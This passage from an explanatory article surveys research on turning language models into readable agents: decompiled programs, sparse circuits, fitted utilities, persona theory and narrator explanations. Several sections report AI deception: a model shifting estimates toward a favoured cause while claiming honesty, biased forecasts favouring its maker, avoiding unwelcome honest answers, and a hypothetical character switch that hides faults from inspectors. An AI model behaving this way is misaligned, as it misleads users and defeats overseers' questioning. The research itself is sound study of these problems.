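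The second stage shortens the program by replacing pieces of it with constants, keeping each replacement that hardly changes the output. Where it can, it also swaps the remaining learned matrices for simple operations from a library, such as "find the same symbol earlier in the text". This stage reduced the program of 16 million lines to three lines. Huang and colleagues count the result as a success if, on at least 90% of inputs, the program makes the same predictions as the network at every position where the network was trained to predict.

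One recovered program handles brackets. The network reads a string of opening and closing brackets, nested at most four deep, and reports which symbols may come next. In plain words, its program is:

1. Work out what share of the symbols so far are start markers, opening brackets and closing brackets.
2. Apply a function f to the three shares.
3. Read the results as scores for the possible next symbols.
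4. Convert each score to a number between 0 and 1 that says whether the symbol is allowed.

The function f is still a learned one, and Huang and colleagues worked out what it does by looking at 11 sample inputs. An opening bracket may come next if

share of opening − share of closing < 4 × share of start markers

A closing bracket may come next if there are more opening brackets than closing ones, and the string may end if the numbers are equal. Every string has exactly one start marker, so the network can use the marker's share of the tokens as a unit for counting. Another bracket may open if the opening share minus the closing share is less than four times the start marker's share. After "(()", the shares are 25% start marker, 50% opening and 25% closing. The difference of 25% is less than 4 × 25%, so another bracket may open. After "((((", the shares are 20%, 80% and 0%. The difference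 of 80% is not less than 4 × 20%, so another bracket may not open.

A person can work through this program by hand, and unlike a transcoder graph, it covers strings of any length up to the tests' limit of 150 symbols. The method succeeded for all eight algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, on which a network trained on short inputs also worked on longer ones. It failed for the three tasks on which no network worked on longer inputs. For formal languages such as the bracket strings, it succeeded on 9 of the 14 that networks could extend to longer inputs and on none of the other three. The researchers think these results reflect the networks themselves, since a network that relies on many special cases may have no short program to recover.

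Each of these networks has at most four layers and does a single task with exact answers. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could be written as a simple RASP program, though parts of one might be. Haggling probably depends on a mix of habits learned from text, which is the kind of computation the method failed to decompile.

### Programs for attention

Work from June 2026 writes programs for parts of real language models. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, studied *attention heads*, the units that decide which earlier tokens each token draws on. They showed a Claude model a summary of where a head looks in sample texts and asked for a Python program that would look in the same places. A program might direct each token to the first word of the text, for example. The researchers scored each program by the overlap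 between its pattern and the head's:

overlap = sum of the smaller weights ÷ sum of the larger weights

where each sum runs over all pairs of tokens. If a head gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2 to two earlier words and the program gives 0.6 and 0.4, the overlap is (0.6 + 0.2) ÷ (0.8 + 0.4), or 67%. Writing 1,664 programs for four models cost about $150. The average overlap, using the best program available for each head, rose from 69% for GPT-2 to 79% for a Llama model with 3 billion weights. The best program was usually one written for a different head.

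When Hayes and colleagues replaced a quarter of the heads with programs, *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose by as little as 16% on average. This is limited evidence that the programs capture what the heads do, because the researchers replaced the easiest heads first, and some of those do very little. In TinyLlama, one of the models, switching off the same heads did no more harm than replacing them with programs, up to about a quarter of the heads. In GPT-2 and Llama, the programs did better than switching the heads off at every proportion tested.

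This work partly fills the gap that circuit tracing leaves around attention. But a program for a head describes only which tokens the head attends to. It doesn't describe what information the head retrieves from them or what the MLPs do with that information, so those parts of the computation remain in the network's weights.

### Training a sparse model next to a dense one

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to train networks that are easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so the network can't easily spread one concept over many neurons.

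The researchers set 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without losing performance. The part that remained, called a *circuit*, had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections in sparse models as in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well.

The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark. Another is positive if the mark is double and negative if it is single. At the end of the text, an attention head attends to the opening mark and copies its type. Removing everything outside a circuit doesn't hurt performance on its task, but removing only the circuit ruins performance.

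Reading a circuit can reveal faults that ordinary testing might miss. Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the text so far. Two opening brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but in a hundred tokens they give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that long lists would confuse the model, and they did, even when the researchers ran the whole network instead of just the circuit. This confirmed that the fault was in the full model, whereas with the four-rule seller, nobody could tell whether the weakness for tiny raises came from the source or from the extraction. Long lists also confused dense models of similar ability.

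Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. In a network of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. A larger network improves this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect the method to produce a readable model as capable as the most advanced models.

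They therefore also tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one. Before each attention step and each MLP, one *bridge* translates the dense model's internal numbers into the sparse model's, and another translates them back. During training, some runs start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other, and the sparse model learns to make the final output match the dense model's. The sparse model can then stand in for the dense model's intermediate steps as well as its answers.

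To test the connection, Gao and colleagues gave the dense model text that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed the one number in the sparse model that represented the type of mark, then used the bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both examples were hand-picked and used a four-layer model, and the researchers call the results preliminary. They suggest training bridged models on narrow but important topics, such as deception or refusal, to save computation. A manufacturer might train one on price negotiations.

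Even a sparse network is mostly unread. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked how many single weights have a short description of when they matter. Their method, published in July 2026, has four steps:

1. Set one weight to zero and find the places in a text where the network's predictions change.
2. Have a language model write a short Python function that picks out such places, for example words like "called" and "shouted".
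3. Restore the weight only where the function applies. At least 75% of the lost accuracy should come back.
4. Restore it only where the function doesn't apply. At most 25% should come back.

The function may apply to no more than half the text, since otherwise a function that applied everywhere would pass. The researchers' headline figure for weights in sparse models is 12–31%. On their strictest test, which uses ten fresh samples of text, 15% of the non-zero weights passed in one of Gao and colleagues' models and 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparsity helps, but even in the sparse models at least 85% of the non-zero weights lack a description that passes this test, and the descriptions that pass cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

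### From a circuit to a seller

Tracing the sales model's refusal of €8,200 would explain only one reply to one message. To get rules, the manufacturer would have to combine such explanations across all the messages buyers might send. Ameisen and colleagues did something similar for two-digit addition, where they could run all 10,000 problems. Even there, 2,931 features played a notable part in the small 18-layer model, far too many to work through by hand.

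Of these results, the decompiled bracket program is the closest to an extracted agent. It is short, runs without the original network, and gives an answer for every input of its kind. But it is a very limited policy, because it only lists the allowed next symbols. A seller's program would have to handle free text, remember earlier offers, and choose between reasonable options. A sparse model with bridges could take free text, but it would be another neural network, and too large to simulate by hand. A user couldn't ask either one why it refused an offer, or hold it to a price.

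These methods may be more useful for checking an agent that came from behaviour. Under rule 3 of the four-rule seller, the asking price falls when an offer is higher than the buyer's previous one. If the sales model works this way, something inside it should represent the previous offer. Researchers could look for this representation, change it from €7,000 to €7,800 without changing the conversation, and see whether the model still lowers its price for an offer of €7,600. If it did, rule 3 would fit the records but not how the model sets its price, and a buyer would have less reason to rely on the rule in a new kind of negotiation.

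## Modelling a source's preferences and character

Decision trees and programs describe what a source does, and circuits describe how it computes. Another kind of model describes the source's preferences, perhaps with only a few numbers. Suppose the milling machine seller values a sale at its price in euros, minus €100 for each week it waits for payment, and values keeping the machine at €8,500. A buyer who knows this can predict the seller's answer to an offer that none of the four rules covers. An offer of €8,800 paid in two weeks is worth €8,600 to the seller, which is more than €8,500, so it should accept.

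Besides these numbers, an agent needs beliefs, such as how likely the buyer is to pay on time, and a procedure for choosing. The numbers predict the source's behaviour only if the source acts on its preferences, and several experiments have put that in doubt.

### From choices to utilities

A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes the chooser prefers. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) estimated such functions for 23 language models. The researchers described two outcomes at a time, such as receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property, and the model had to answer A or B. They asked each question with the outcomes in both orders, because the order can affect the answer.

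A model may choose differently when it sees the same pair again. A *random-utility model* allows for this by letting the utility of each outcome vary around an average μ with variance σ². The chance of choosing A over B is then

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) ÷ √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A computer searches for the averages and variances that best fit the recorded choices.

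Suppose the sales model compares three outcomes: (A) €9,000 today, (B) €9,300 in a month and (C) keeping the machine. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every variance be 0.5, so that the square root is 1. If the model chooses A over B 69% of the time, A's utility is 0.5 higher than B's. If it chooses B over C 84% of the time, B's utility is 1 higher than C's. Setting C at 0 puts B at 1 and A at 1.5, and the formula predicts that the model will choose A over C 93% of the time. Comparing this prediction with the model's actual choices between A and C tests the fit. If the model usually chose C over A, it would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no utilities could reproduce those preferences.

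In the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed such a circle. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that researchers don't need to repeat a question to estimate the odds when the answer is a single token. The difference between the network's internal scores for the two permitted answers determines those odds, so it can serve as the utility gap.

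A model can name a preferred outcome without having to act on it, so *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova et al., 2026) made 20 models carry out, or at least begin, whichever task they chose. The models had clear preferences here too. The most and least popular types of question were typically more than 600 points apart on the Elo scale used in chess. With a gap of 600 points, a model would choose the more popular type about 97% of the time. All 20 models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the user would not welcome, although they often disagreed about which questions those were. A seller with the same tendency might avoid a question about worn bearings.

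### Outcomes that models did not work for

A model may rank one outcome above another without working harder to bring it about. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this with seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus.

The researchers first fitted utilities in four domains. Three concerned saving lives, and their outcomes differed in how many were saved and in the religion, country or animal species of those saved. The fourth consisted of political policies. Each of the 28 fits, one per model and domain, covered between 136 and 168 outcomes. The researchers held back 5% of the pairs to test the fits, which predicted the models' choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889. By the usual standard, the fits describe the sources' preferences extremely well.

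The second stage tested whether the preferences affected the models' work:

1. A model received a writing task: an essay, a summary of a grant proposal, a report on a technical incident, or a translation from Chinese.
2. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's text won.
3. The model did the task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third of the same ranking.
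4. Three other language models compared the two texts in both orders, without seeing the promised outcomes, and voted for the better one or a tie.

There were 75 pairs for each combination of model, task and domain, which made 8,400 comparisons in total. Zhou and Ackerman then ran three similar contests to check that the set-up could detect a difference in quality. In the first, one prompt ended by pleading with the model to try as hard as possible. In the second, one prompt called the model "world-class" at the task and the other called it "skilled". In the third, one prompt said that winning would fund something harmful, and the other mentioned no sponsor. The table shows how often the first text in each comparison won, excluding ties.

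| Comparison | All tasks | Essays | Grant summaries | Incident reports | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred | 51.2% | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% |
| Plea for effort against none | 76.8% | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% |
| "World-class" against "skilled" | 61.2% | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% |
| Harmful outcome against none | 40.5% | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% |

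The preferred outcome made no detectable difference. The 95% interval for its overall win rate runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, and its win rate was not reliably above 50% in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The plea for effort had a win rate reliably above 50% in 25 combinations, and "world-class" did in ten.

Zhou and Ackerman also checked several other explanations. Larger gaps in utility did not produce more wins, so the outcomes were probably not too similar. The models weren't already doing their best, because a plea for effort easily beat the ordinary prompt, while texts written for preferred outcomes won against it only 48.6% of the time. Letting the models reason before writing essays didn't change the results. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 people did not lead to better texts than a prompt with nothing at stake.

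The result is strong for these models and tasks, but it doesn't show that language models never act on what they prefer. More than half of the comparisons were ties, and the interval doesn't rule out a small effect. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but they did not simply ignore the promise, since they wrote worse texts when the sponsor's cause was harmful. The researchers did not test the most advanced models.

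There is also evidence on the other side. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. In one run, where the good cause would get the money if the estimate was below 40 million, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and kept revising its assumptions until it reached 36 million, while insisting that it was being honest. Claude models also gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, which makes Claude, than in OpenAI. In an exploratory experiment, models put more effort into a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

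Betley and colleagues note that many of these biases are small, and they infer some of the values from the same behaviour that the values are supposed to explain. Still, the two sets of results are compatible, because a preference may affect an uncertain estimate without making a model write better essays. The sales model's preferences might likewise affect its claims about market prices more than how hard it bargains. Anyone who hopes to bargain with a model by offering it something it wants should first check that the model will change its behaviour to get it.

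### Beliefs, values and mistakes

If the sales model refuses €8,200, it may place little value on a quick sale, or it may wrongly expect a better offer tomorrow. A buyer could correct the expectation with market evidence, but would have to pay more to overcome the preference. We can't tell which explanation is right by fitting a utility function to the refusals alone.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tried to separate beliefs from preferences in four simplified medical tasks. They described a patient and asked the model for the probability p that the patient was ill. Separately, they asked it to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. Each action has an expected cost:

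- diagnose: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm
- rule out: p × cost of a missed illness
- defer: a fixed cost

The model of choice is

P(action) = e^(−expected cost of that action) ÷ sum of the same term for all three actions

and the researchers looked for the three costs that made the recorded decisions most probable. For example, let p be 20%, and let the costs be 1 for a false alarm, 10 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring. The expected costs are then 0.8, 2 and 0.5, which gives a 38% chance of diagnosing, 11% of ruling out and 51% of deferring.

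The researchers also asked the models what costs they used. The self-reported costs matched 24–60% of decisions, depending on the model and the question, while the fitted costs matched 61–82%. The fitted costs had an advantage because they were derived from the same decisions. In some tasks, the models also almost always deferred, which is easy to match. But the difference is large enough to suggest that a model's decisions are a better guide to its priorities than its own account of them.

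Beliefs and preferences were less separate than the formula implies. When Yamin and colleagues gave the models the correct probabilities, the models also began to act as if deferring cost more. Predictions that corrected the beliefs but kept the old costs had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvement in decisions, compared with 0.75 for predictions that used newly fitted costs. So a buyer who sends the sales model a market report may change the model's apparent preferences as well as its beliefs.

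A source may also plan badly or choose carelessly. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, October 2026) fitted preferences and such imperfections together. Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B played games of up to five rounds with a partner that followed a known script. In one game, players decide how many of their ten tokens to put in a shared pot. Suppose each token in the pot returns 0.5 tokens to the giver and 0.8 to the partner. A player that values only its own payoff would lose 0.5 per token, so it gives nothing. A player that values both payoffs equally gains 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.15 per token, so it gives everything.

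A stingy player may be selfish, but it may also fail to foresee that the partner will respond in kind. The fitted model therefore has weights for money, altruism, equality and the environment, plus five numbers for how the player chooses: how consistently it picks the better action, how much it discounts later rewards, how often it looks only one step ahead (ω), how strongly it tends to repeat its last action, and how often it picks at random (ε). With eleven possible actions, the last step of the calculation is

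P(action) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × P(action, planning ahead) + ω × P(action, one step)] + ε ÷ 11

Abels and colleagues also gave the models 15 tests of one-off choices, most of them established in research on people. All three models valued the other party's payoff about as much as their own in these tests, but their altruism was close to zero in all three games. The difference remained in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, so poor planning can't fully explain it.

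Choices in one game predicted choices in another much better. When models were instructed to adopt certain priorities, the numbers fitted in one game usually predicted the choices in another at least as accurately as a perfect planner that knew the instructions. This is encouraging for extraction because nine numbers carried over to a game with different rules. It also suggests that the manufacturer should fit the seller's preferences to negotiations rather than to a questionnaire. However, a person can't work out several rounds of planning by hand, and real buyers don't announce their strategy. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that different mixtures of preferences and imperfections may fit the same choices.

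Some mistakes are hard to explain by either beliefs or values. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had to fetch a key and reach a goal on a small grid. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it. Values fitted to the model's moves predicted 45.2% of new moves when it reasoned first, but only 29.2% when it had to move without reasoning. Guessing among the four directions would give 25%.

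### The character that users talk to

Each of these fits assigns the model a single set of preferences, but instructions can change what it chooses. Abels and colleagues gave the same three networks 24 different sets of priorities, and the preferences they inferred from the games broadly matched those priorities, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92. A fitted utility function may therefore describe one of many roles that the network can play.

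Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop this idea, which they credit to earlier writers, in *The Persona Selection Model*. A language model first learns to predict text, much of it written by or about people, so it learns to simulate many characters. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant. According to the persona selection model, users mostly talk to this character, and its traits largely explain what the system does. Marks and colleagues compare the network to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's story.

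Their best evidence comes from odd effects of training. A model trained to write insecure code for users who didn't ask for it may start to express a wish to harm people. This doesn't happen if the training prompts ask for insecure code. The code is the same in both cases, but it suggests a malicious character only when the user didn't ask for it. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German, but included no examples of Pangolin's answers. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German.

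Researchers have also found signs of the character inside networks. One direction in a network's internal activity separates the Assistant from other characters. This direction exists even before the training that creates the Assistant, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people. A feature that controls the malicious behaviour in one model also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters.

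Other behaviour fits the theory less well. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 said it was incorrect and then said it was correct, which is not how a knowledgeable character would talk. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to the network's failure to portray the character well. This explanation may be right, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any strange answer could count as a poor portrayal.

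### Would the character speak for the whole?

If the theory is right, a large model may already contain something simpler than itself. People can often predict how a character will behave from a short description, much as they predict how a colleague will behave. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) suggests that a combination of *persona vectors*, directions in a network's activity that correspond to traits, could specify a model's dispositions in a given conversation. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) argues that if a model has a self at all, it is the Assistant.

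But the Assistant is not an extracted agent in the sense used here. It has no program of its own and acts only when the whole network runs, so it is no easier to simulate by hand than the network. A list of traits is easy to read but doesn't determine actions. For example, a buyer may know that the seller is honest and fairly patient, but can't predict from this whether it will accept €8,450.

It is also unclear whether only the Assistant's goals matter. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. At the other, the network is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own purposes and could stop doing so. In between, a simple mechanism might select which character appears, another humanlike character might be playing the Assistant, or the network might be generating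 a story in which a helpful assistant later turns bad.

One experiment shows that the Assistant's preferences can affect text that the Assistant isn't writing. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. If it landed heads, the model would solve a problem about dice, and if tails, it would plan the poisoning of a city's water supply. When the model continued the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 variations, the network before assistant training was usually about equally likely to write either. The network itself may have acquired the preferences, or the character's traits may affect everything the network writes. Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence settles which explanation is right. They also point out that, outside conversations, models trained as assistants mostly continue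 text as models without that training do, which counts against a hidden agent with strong goals of its own.

Even a simple mechanism for choosing characters could mislead someone who questions the Assistant. In an example by Marks and colleagues, a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to simulate an Alice who lies. Or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, and Bob would truthfully say he doesn't know.

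A sales model could develop the same habit if its training rewarded sales. It might usually simulate a seller who has read the milling machine's service history, but switch to one who hasn't read it when a buyer asks about faults. An inspector could question both sellers and find them honest, but neither could warn the inspector about the switching, because the switching isn't part of either character.

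## Asking an extracted agent questions

An inspector who questions the sales model gets answers only from whichever character the network is portraying. An extracted agent should be easier to question, because people can see all of its parts. They can read its rules, run it on hypothetical cases, or give the rules to another language model and ask it questions in ordinary language.

### Reading, running and asking

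Reading the four rules for selling the milling machine can settle a question for every case. A buyer who wants to know the lowest price the program accepts will find €8,500 in rule 2. A buyer who wonders whether to mention a cheaper rival can see that it will make no difference, because no rule refers to rivals. Trial runs could not establish that as firmly. But reading gets harder when rules interact over several rounds, as rules 3 and 4 do.

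Running the program shows what happens in a particular case. For example, when a buyer repeats an offer of €7,600, the asking price stays at €9,500. Changing the offer can also show exactly why. An offer of €7,601 would have lowered the price to €9,000, so the price didn't change because the offer had not risen. But the buyer has to think of the right cases to try, and one who tries only large raises will never learn that €1 is enough.

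Asking in ordinary language takes the least effort. The buyer types "Why didn't you lower the price?", and a language model, called the *narrator*, reads the rules and the record of offers and writes a reply. It may correctly reply that the price falls only when an offer is higher than the one before. It may also reply that €7,600 is too far below the market value of such machines, a reason a seller might give but one that isn't in the rules. A buyer who believes this might raise the offer to €8,300, when €7,601 would have had the same effect.

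Some systems limit what the narrator does. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model only to turn a question, such as when the agent will take a certain action, into a search of the agent's past behaviour. Ordinary software then summarizes the matching records, and a fixed template puts the summary into words. The researchers tried three language models in place of the template, but the models left out some of the information. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to choose an analysis tool for each question. Some of these tools work out what would have happened under a different rule. A narrator for the milling machine could likewise run the four rules on a hypothetical offer from a buyer instead of guessing the result.

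### From a decision tree to a sentence

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Your Agent*, built a narrator for agents whose policies nobody can read. Their method has three steps:

1. Copy the policy into a decision tree with DAgger. This happens once for each agent.
2. For the situation in question, follow the tree from its first test to the action, and record the tests along the way. This record is the *decision path*.
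3. Give the path to a language model, along with a description of the task and some worked examples, and have it explain the action. The user can then ask follow-up questions.

The researchers tried this on a simulated rescue mission in a building with 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Suppose the engineer moves east, towards both an unexplored room and some rubble. If the path tests only whether rooms have been explored, the language model can infer that the engineer is exploring and ignoring the rubble for now. For agents that explored first, the model named the right strategy in 90% of ambiguous cases like this. When it was given examples of the agent's past actions instead of the path, it never named the right strategy, because it assumed the agents dealt with rubble and victims as soon as they found them.

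Other agents followed a fixed route and ignored both rubble and victims. The table shows how the language model did with these agents. Each percentage for strategies and actions comes from only 20 cases.

| What the language model received | Named the strategy | Predicted the next action | Rate of invented facts in explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision path | 80% | 40% | 5% |
| Examples of past actions | 5% | 65% | 57% |
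| Neither | 0% | 35% | 30% |

The examples let the model predict many moves and identify that the agent kept going north and south, but it never gave the right reason. The path helped more with explaining moves than with predicting them, since it contains only the tests behind the current action and may reveal little about the next one. A buyer who wants to predict the seller's next price and an inspector who wants to know how the seller works may therefore need different explanations.

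### What participants preferred and what they could predict

In the 2023 work, 40 people compared pairs of explanations and chose the more helpful one, giving 1,106 answers. They preferred explanations written from decision paths to those written from examples and to a template that listed the tests on the path. They didn't prefer a human expert's explanations to those written from paths. Invented facts had no detectable effect on their choices, although about half of the explanations written from examples contained an invented fact or faulty reasoning. In a separate study, ten people could also chat with the language model. They found this helpful when the agent unexpectedly explored first, but not when it cleared rubble straight away.

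*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested understanding more directly, by having 29 university students predict an agent's next move, first without an explanation and then with one. The odds of a correct prediction were about 4 times as high with a path explanation as with none, which would take someone from being right 50% of the time to 80%. The odds with a path explanation were also 14 times as high as with explanations written from examples and 18 times as high as with the template. The students did about as well with path explanations as with a human expert's.

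These ratios suggest that the template and the explanations written from examples were worse than no explanation, although the study was not designed to test this. The template's result is surprising because the template reported the tree's tests exactly. Evidently, a faithful list of tests can be hard to use even when it covers only one decision.

The students' preferences poorly matched what helped them. They predicted far better with path explanations than with explanations written from examples, but showed no significant preference for them. They did prefer the human expert's explanations, which hadn't significantly improved their predictions. In interviews, some said they had accepted explanations that didn't fit the agent's strategy because the explanations could have been true of some other agent.

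The students also couldn't tell which facts a narrator had invented. Invented facts had no significant effect on their predictions, possibly because a made-up detail about a room doesn't affect where an engineer goes next. They may matter more in bargaining, where a made-up lowest price could cost a buyer hundreds of euros.

### Two layers of error

An explanation of this kind can be wrong because the tree doesn't match the source or because the narrator misdescribes the tree. If the tree matches the source in 90% of situations, the narrator describes the tree correctly 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, both are right only 81% of the time. A buyer who receives a wrong answer can't tell whether the tree or the narrator was at fault without checking the rules.

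*Behaviour trees*, which robot designers use to arrange conditions and actions in a readable structure, have the same problem. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) points out that a language model's explanation is not guaranteed to match the tree's reasoning, so it builds answers from the tree's structure instead.

*Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) measures how often language models get the underlying facts wrong. The tests used seven small worlds, including a slippery 4×4 grid and the puzzle of getting a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. In worlds this small, software can calculate the exact chance of success from every situation, so the researchers could check answers to questions such as which action is best, which of two situations is safer, and whether a situation is a dead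 end. They deliberately chose difficult cases. A reasoning model passed 85% of the tests and a mid-sized model 70%, while a model with a billion weights did worse than random guessing.

These questions are about the world the agent acts in, not any particular agent's policy. A narrator that passes could still misreport why an agent acted, but one that can't identify the best action can't reliably explain that an agent chose it because it was best. For the milling machine, software could check a narrator's answers even more directly by running the four rules on the same offers.

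### Answering "what", "how" and "why" from behaviour

People often want to know what an agent is trying to achieve, and a list of tests doesn't show this. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to answer such questions from records of the agent's behaviour, without a language model or access to the agent's policy.

1. A person chooses the facts that describe a situation, such as what the agent is holding.
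2. Software counts how often each action and each new situation followed each situation in the records. These frequencies form a *policy graph*.
3. The person proposes desires that the agent might have. A desire is a set of situations together with an action that would fulfil it there. In the cooking game Overcooked, the desire to deliver soup is fulfilled by using the serving area while holding soup.
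4. Software calculates how likely the agent is to go on to fulfil each desire from each situation.

For a desire d and a situation s, the probability is

I(d, s) = sum over paths from s of P(path) × P(fulfilling action | last situation)

where the paths are all the routes to a situation in which the agent could fulfil d. If I(d, s) reaches a chosen level, called the *commitment threshold*, the agent counts as intending d.

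The answer to "What do you intend to do?" is the list of desires above the threshold. To answer "How?", the software repeatedly picks the step that makes fulfilment most likely. One agent's plan for delivering soup was to fill its dish from the pot, move right, move down and hand the soup over. The answer to "Why this action?" is how much the action is expected to raise the probability of fulfilment.

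Suppose records of the sales model show that it responds to a low offer by cutting its price half the time and holding firm the other half. After a cut, 80% of buyers make a serious offer, compared with 40% when it holds firm. The model accepts 90% of serious offers, and otherwise the talks end. The chance of a sale is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% after a cut and 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% after holding firm, which averages to 54% before the model chooses. The answer to "Why did you cut the price?" would be that the cut raised the chance of a sale from 54% to 72%. The model already intends to sell when the low offer arrives if the threshold is 50%, but not if it is 60%.

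A higher threshold therefore makes the attributed intentions more reliable but leaves more of the agent's behaviour unexplained. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues measure clarity, which they call interpretability, as the share of time in which the agent has at least one attributed intention. Reliability is the probability that the agent fulfils an intention once the method attributes it. At a threshold of 50%, one Overcooked agent had an attributed intention 77% of the time and fulfilled it with a probability of 91%. In another kitchen, agents that specialized in delivering soup had an attributed intention only about 15% of the time.

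Reliability means little when clarity is low. An agent that acted at random seemed to fulfil its intentions reliably, but it had any intentions less than 0.1% of the time. The results also depend on which desires people write down, since no others can appear in an answer. *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (2025), for example, applies the method to cars with handwritten desires, such as letting a pedestrian cross. Periods without a clear intention can still be informative. During one long period, an Overcooked agent turned out to be stuck because its partner wasn't passing it a plate.

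Policy graphs can't properly answer "Why didn't you do something else?" because the records may contain few or no cases of the agent doing the other thing. The four-rule program doesn't have this limitation, since a buyer can run it on any offer. However, the result doesn't show what the large model would do.

### Summaries of a whole policy

A language model can also summarize an agent's general behaviour without any tree or graph. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, AAMAS 2026) presents a method for this called SySLLM. Software describes each step of an agent's recorded behaviour in words, and GPT-4 Turbo condenses the descriptions into a summary. According to one summary, an agent with a narrow view followed the wall on its right until it met an obstacle.

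To check SySLLM's summaries, experts watched two-minute videos of eight agents and wrote their own. SySLLM's summaries covered 84% of the experts' points, and the experts' summaries supported 84% of SySLLM's points, with partial matches counting half in both. Every expert rejected SySLLM's claim that one agent frequently checked for walls in its path and in neighbouring squares. The scores measure agreement with people who watched short videos, so an error that SySLLM and the experts shared would count as a match. These summaries are also not extracted agents, because nobody can run one to see what the agent would do next.

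In a study with 192 people, 75.5% preferred SySLLM's summaries to videos of selected moments. The participants then tried to pick out the agent from three short clips, using either a summary or the selected moments. The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, but for one of the three agents, the people who had read a summary were more confident.

### Feeling informed and predicting correctly

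Several other experiments have found the same gap. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes one in which people had to choose the best age to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. Some received useful explanations and others empty ones. The groups were equally satisfied, but only the useful explanations improved people's understanding on objective tests.

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with four different goals, such as eating dots or losing a life as fast as possible. They asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation of its behaviour. With four possible goals, guessing would be right 25% of the time. Understanding is the average rating on a scale from 1 to 5.

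| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards the agent expects | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence giving the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Picture highlighting what influenced the next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

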